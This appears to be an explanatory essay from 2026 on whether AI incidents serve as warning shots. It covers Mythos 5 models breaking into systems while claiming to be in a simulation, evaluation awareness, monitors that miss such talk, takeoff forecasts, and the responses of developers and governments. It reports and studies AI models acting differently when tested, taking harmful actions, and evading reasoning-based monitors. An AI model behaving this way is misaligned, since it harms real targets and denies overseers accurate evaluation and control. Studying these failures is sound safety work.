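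In the worst case, a dangerous model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose a safe model always passes, and a dangerous model passes 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never suspects one, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by five. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it passes about 97% of the time, and a pass raises those odds by only about 3%, which is almost no evidence of safety.

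A model can suspect a test without changing what it does, so the real loss is probably smaller. Anthropic tried to measure this with tools that examine a model's internal activity, and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. But the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it's hard to decide how far to discount a good result.

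### What went wrong

When Anthropic reported the first three break-ins on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. In September it instead called the behaviour misaligned, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

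Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it restarted a model from an earlier point in an incident with edited evidence. In the worst case, clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

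In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the AISI case. In simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

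The first diagnosis mattered because a company that blames the configuration will fix only the configuration, and its next model will be just as reckless in some other setting. The model's own account can also mislead an automated monitor. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because of the model's talk of a simulation. Anthropic found that monitors able to block actions as they happened would reliably have caught these behaviours.

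Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had predicted trouble at this stage. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argued that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They compared AI companies to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that the poison was mercury. The companies grow their models through training and don't understand them the way NASA's engineers understood the Apollo spacecraft. Those engineers understood every part, so after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, they could identify the likely causes, down to worn insulation on a wire. Six of the seven later Apollo missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

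They also expected people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. A disaster caused by a superintelligence would leave nobody able to respond, so only one caused by a much weaker AI could serve as a warning. A company could then argue that the AI had failed because it wasn't smart enough, and that the answer was to build a smarter one.

The events of 2026 support part of this complaint. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. But a developer can learn something useful about a failure without completely explaining it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

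This is a good reply for failures that people can survive, but it is much less reassuring for those they can't, because a model that does the harmful thing 30% of the time will soon do it. The lower figure may also be too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the newer models harmed their targets only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

### Three years, or less

Davidson's 2023 model is a useful test of the fourth premise because it has no sudden jumps. His central estimate was about three years from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He guessed that AI far better than people at almost all such work would follow within one to twelve months. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the model's progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

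The model ranks AI systems by the amount of computing needed to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do everything would need about 10,000 times as much computing as AI able to do 20%, though he thought the figure could be anywhere from ten to a billion. At the initial growth rate he expected, tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. But growth then speeds up because impressive early systems attract more money and AI does more of the research.

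Davidson illustrated the second effect with a rough calculation. He supposed that 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 years of work. By the time AGI arrives, the easy discoveries will be gone, so he made the next doubling a hundred times harder. But the computers that trained the AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it:

4,000,000 years of work / 100,000,000 copies = 0.04 years

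That is about two weeks, though Davidson's own rough answer was a month. The estimate assumes that 100 million copies can usefully work at once, but some would have to wait for training runs to finish or for factories to make more chips. Davidson's full model includes such bottlenecks, and if they are strong enough, the explosion doesn't happen.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden looked more closely at the case where software improves without any extra chips. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. This is still a forecast of continuous improvement, but it leaves much less time than the 2023 model to study a failure in one system before the next arrives.

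METR has also found rapid improvement in existing models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, or a thousandfold over Davidson's three years.

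growth during a delay = 2^(months of delay / 3.6)

About seven months passed between the January break-in and its discovery in August. At METR's pace, time horizons would have nearly quadrupled in that time. By the time Anthropic learned of this failure, it had built much more capable models. Longer time horizons don't necessarily make a model more dangerous, and nobody knows how close AI is to a point of no return. But if noticing and diagnosing failures keeps taking as long while progress speeds up, the AI involved in each failure will be further behind the frontier by the time people understand what went wrong.

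Developers can shorten some of these delays. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in monitors that are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An hour is short even in a very fast takeoff. But the procedure stops only behaviour the monitors can detect, and working out what caused the behaviour still takes weeks or months.

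### Whether people act

Yudkowsky's second objection was that alarm need not lead to a sensible response, as with the slow official reaction to Covid. He added that warnings don't have to grow in proportion to the danger. A year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was no attack a tenth as large with headlines a tenth as big. Even if there had been, he thought, the world would not have responded a tenth as strongly.

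By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had more examples of unheeded warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they pointed out that Covid had not led the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although experts still disagreed about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the two writers described the world's response as "a collective shrug". They expected that by the time an escape attempt succeeded, people would be used to hearing about such attempts.

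But Yudkowsky and Soares also described a shock that had led to drastic action. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in governments had prepared for one. This is surprisingly close to Christiano's warning in 2018. He was much more confident that people would get a chance to respond, but both sides thought people would waste that chance unless they prepared.

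The developers' response is now more than "a collective shrug". OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also states that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, and AISI no longer gives models internet access as a standard part of its security tests.

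These were real sacrifices and changes, and they support Shah's expectation that developers would try to fix problems. But OpenAI's second pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, only a month after the company had announced new protections. The two pauses also lasted about 25 days in total, so even if they had stopped all AI progress, the delay would have been less than a quarter of METR's doubling time.

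OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, went further in principle. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other dangerous industries. For now OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal, because new abilities keep producing new behaviour. A rule that allowed training only with a convincing safety case would be a much stronger response than a pause, but a company can't be sure its rivals will follow the same rule.

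The public has had less reason to react. One recent analysis of possible AI disasters argued that a useful warning has to be vivid, sudden and surprising, and that people must blame AI for it and want less AI afterwards. It cited the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but people remembered the queues for petrol. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid made little impression outside the security field. The break-ins of 2026 clearly involved AI, but they caused nothing like a fuel shortage. Even a vivid attack might lead to more AI development, since companies can argue that defenders need better AI too.

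Governments have begun to respond, but slowly. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By then, more than four months had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure, enough time for time horizons to more than double at the pace METR measured. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine AI companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, an October article in The Next Web, noted that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing entirely outside the law.
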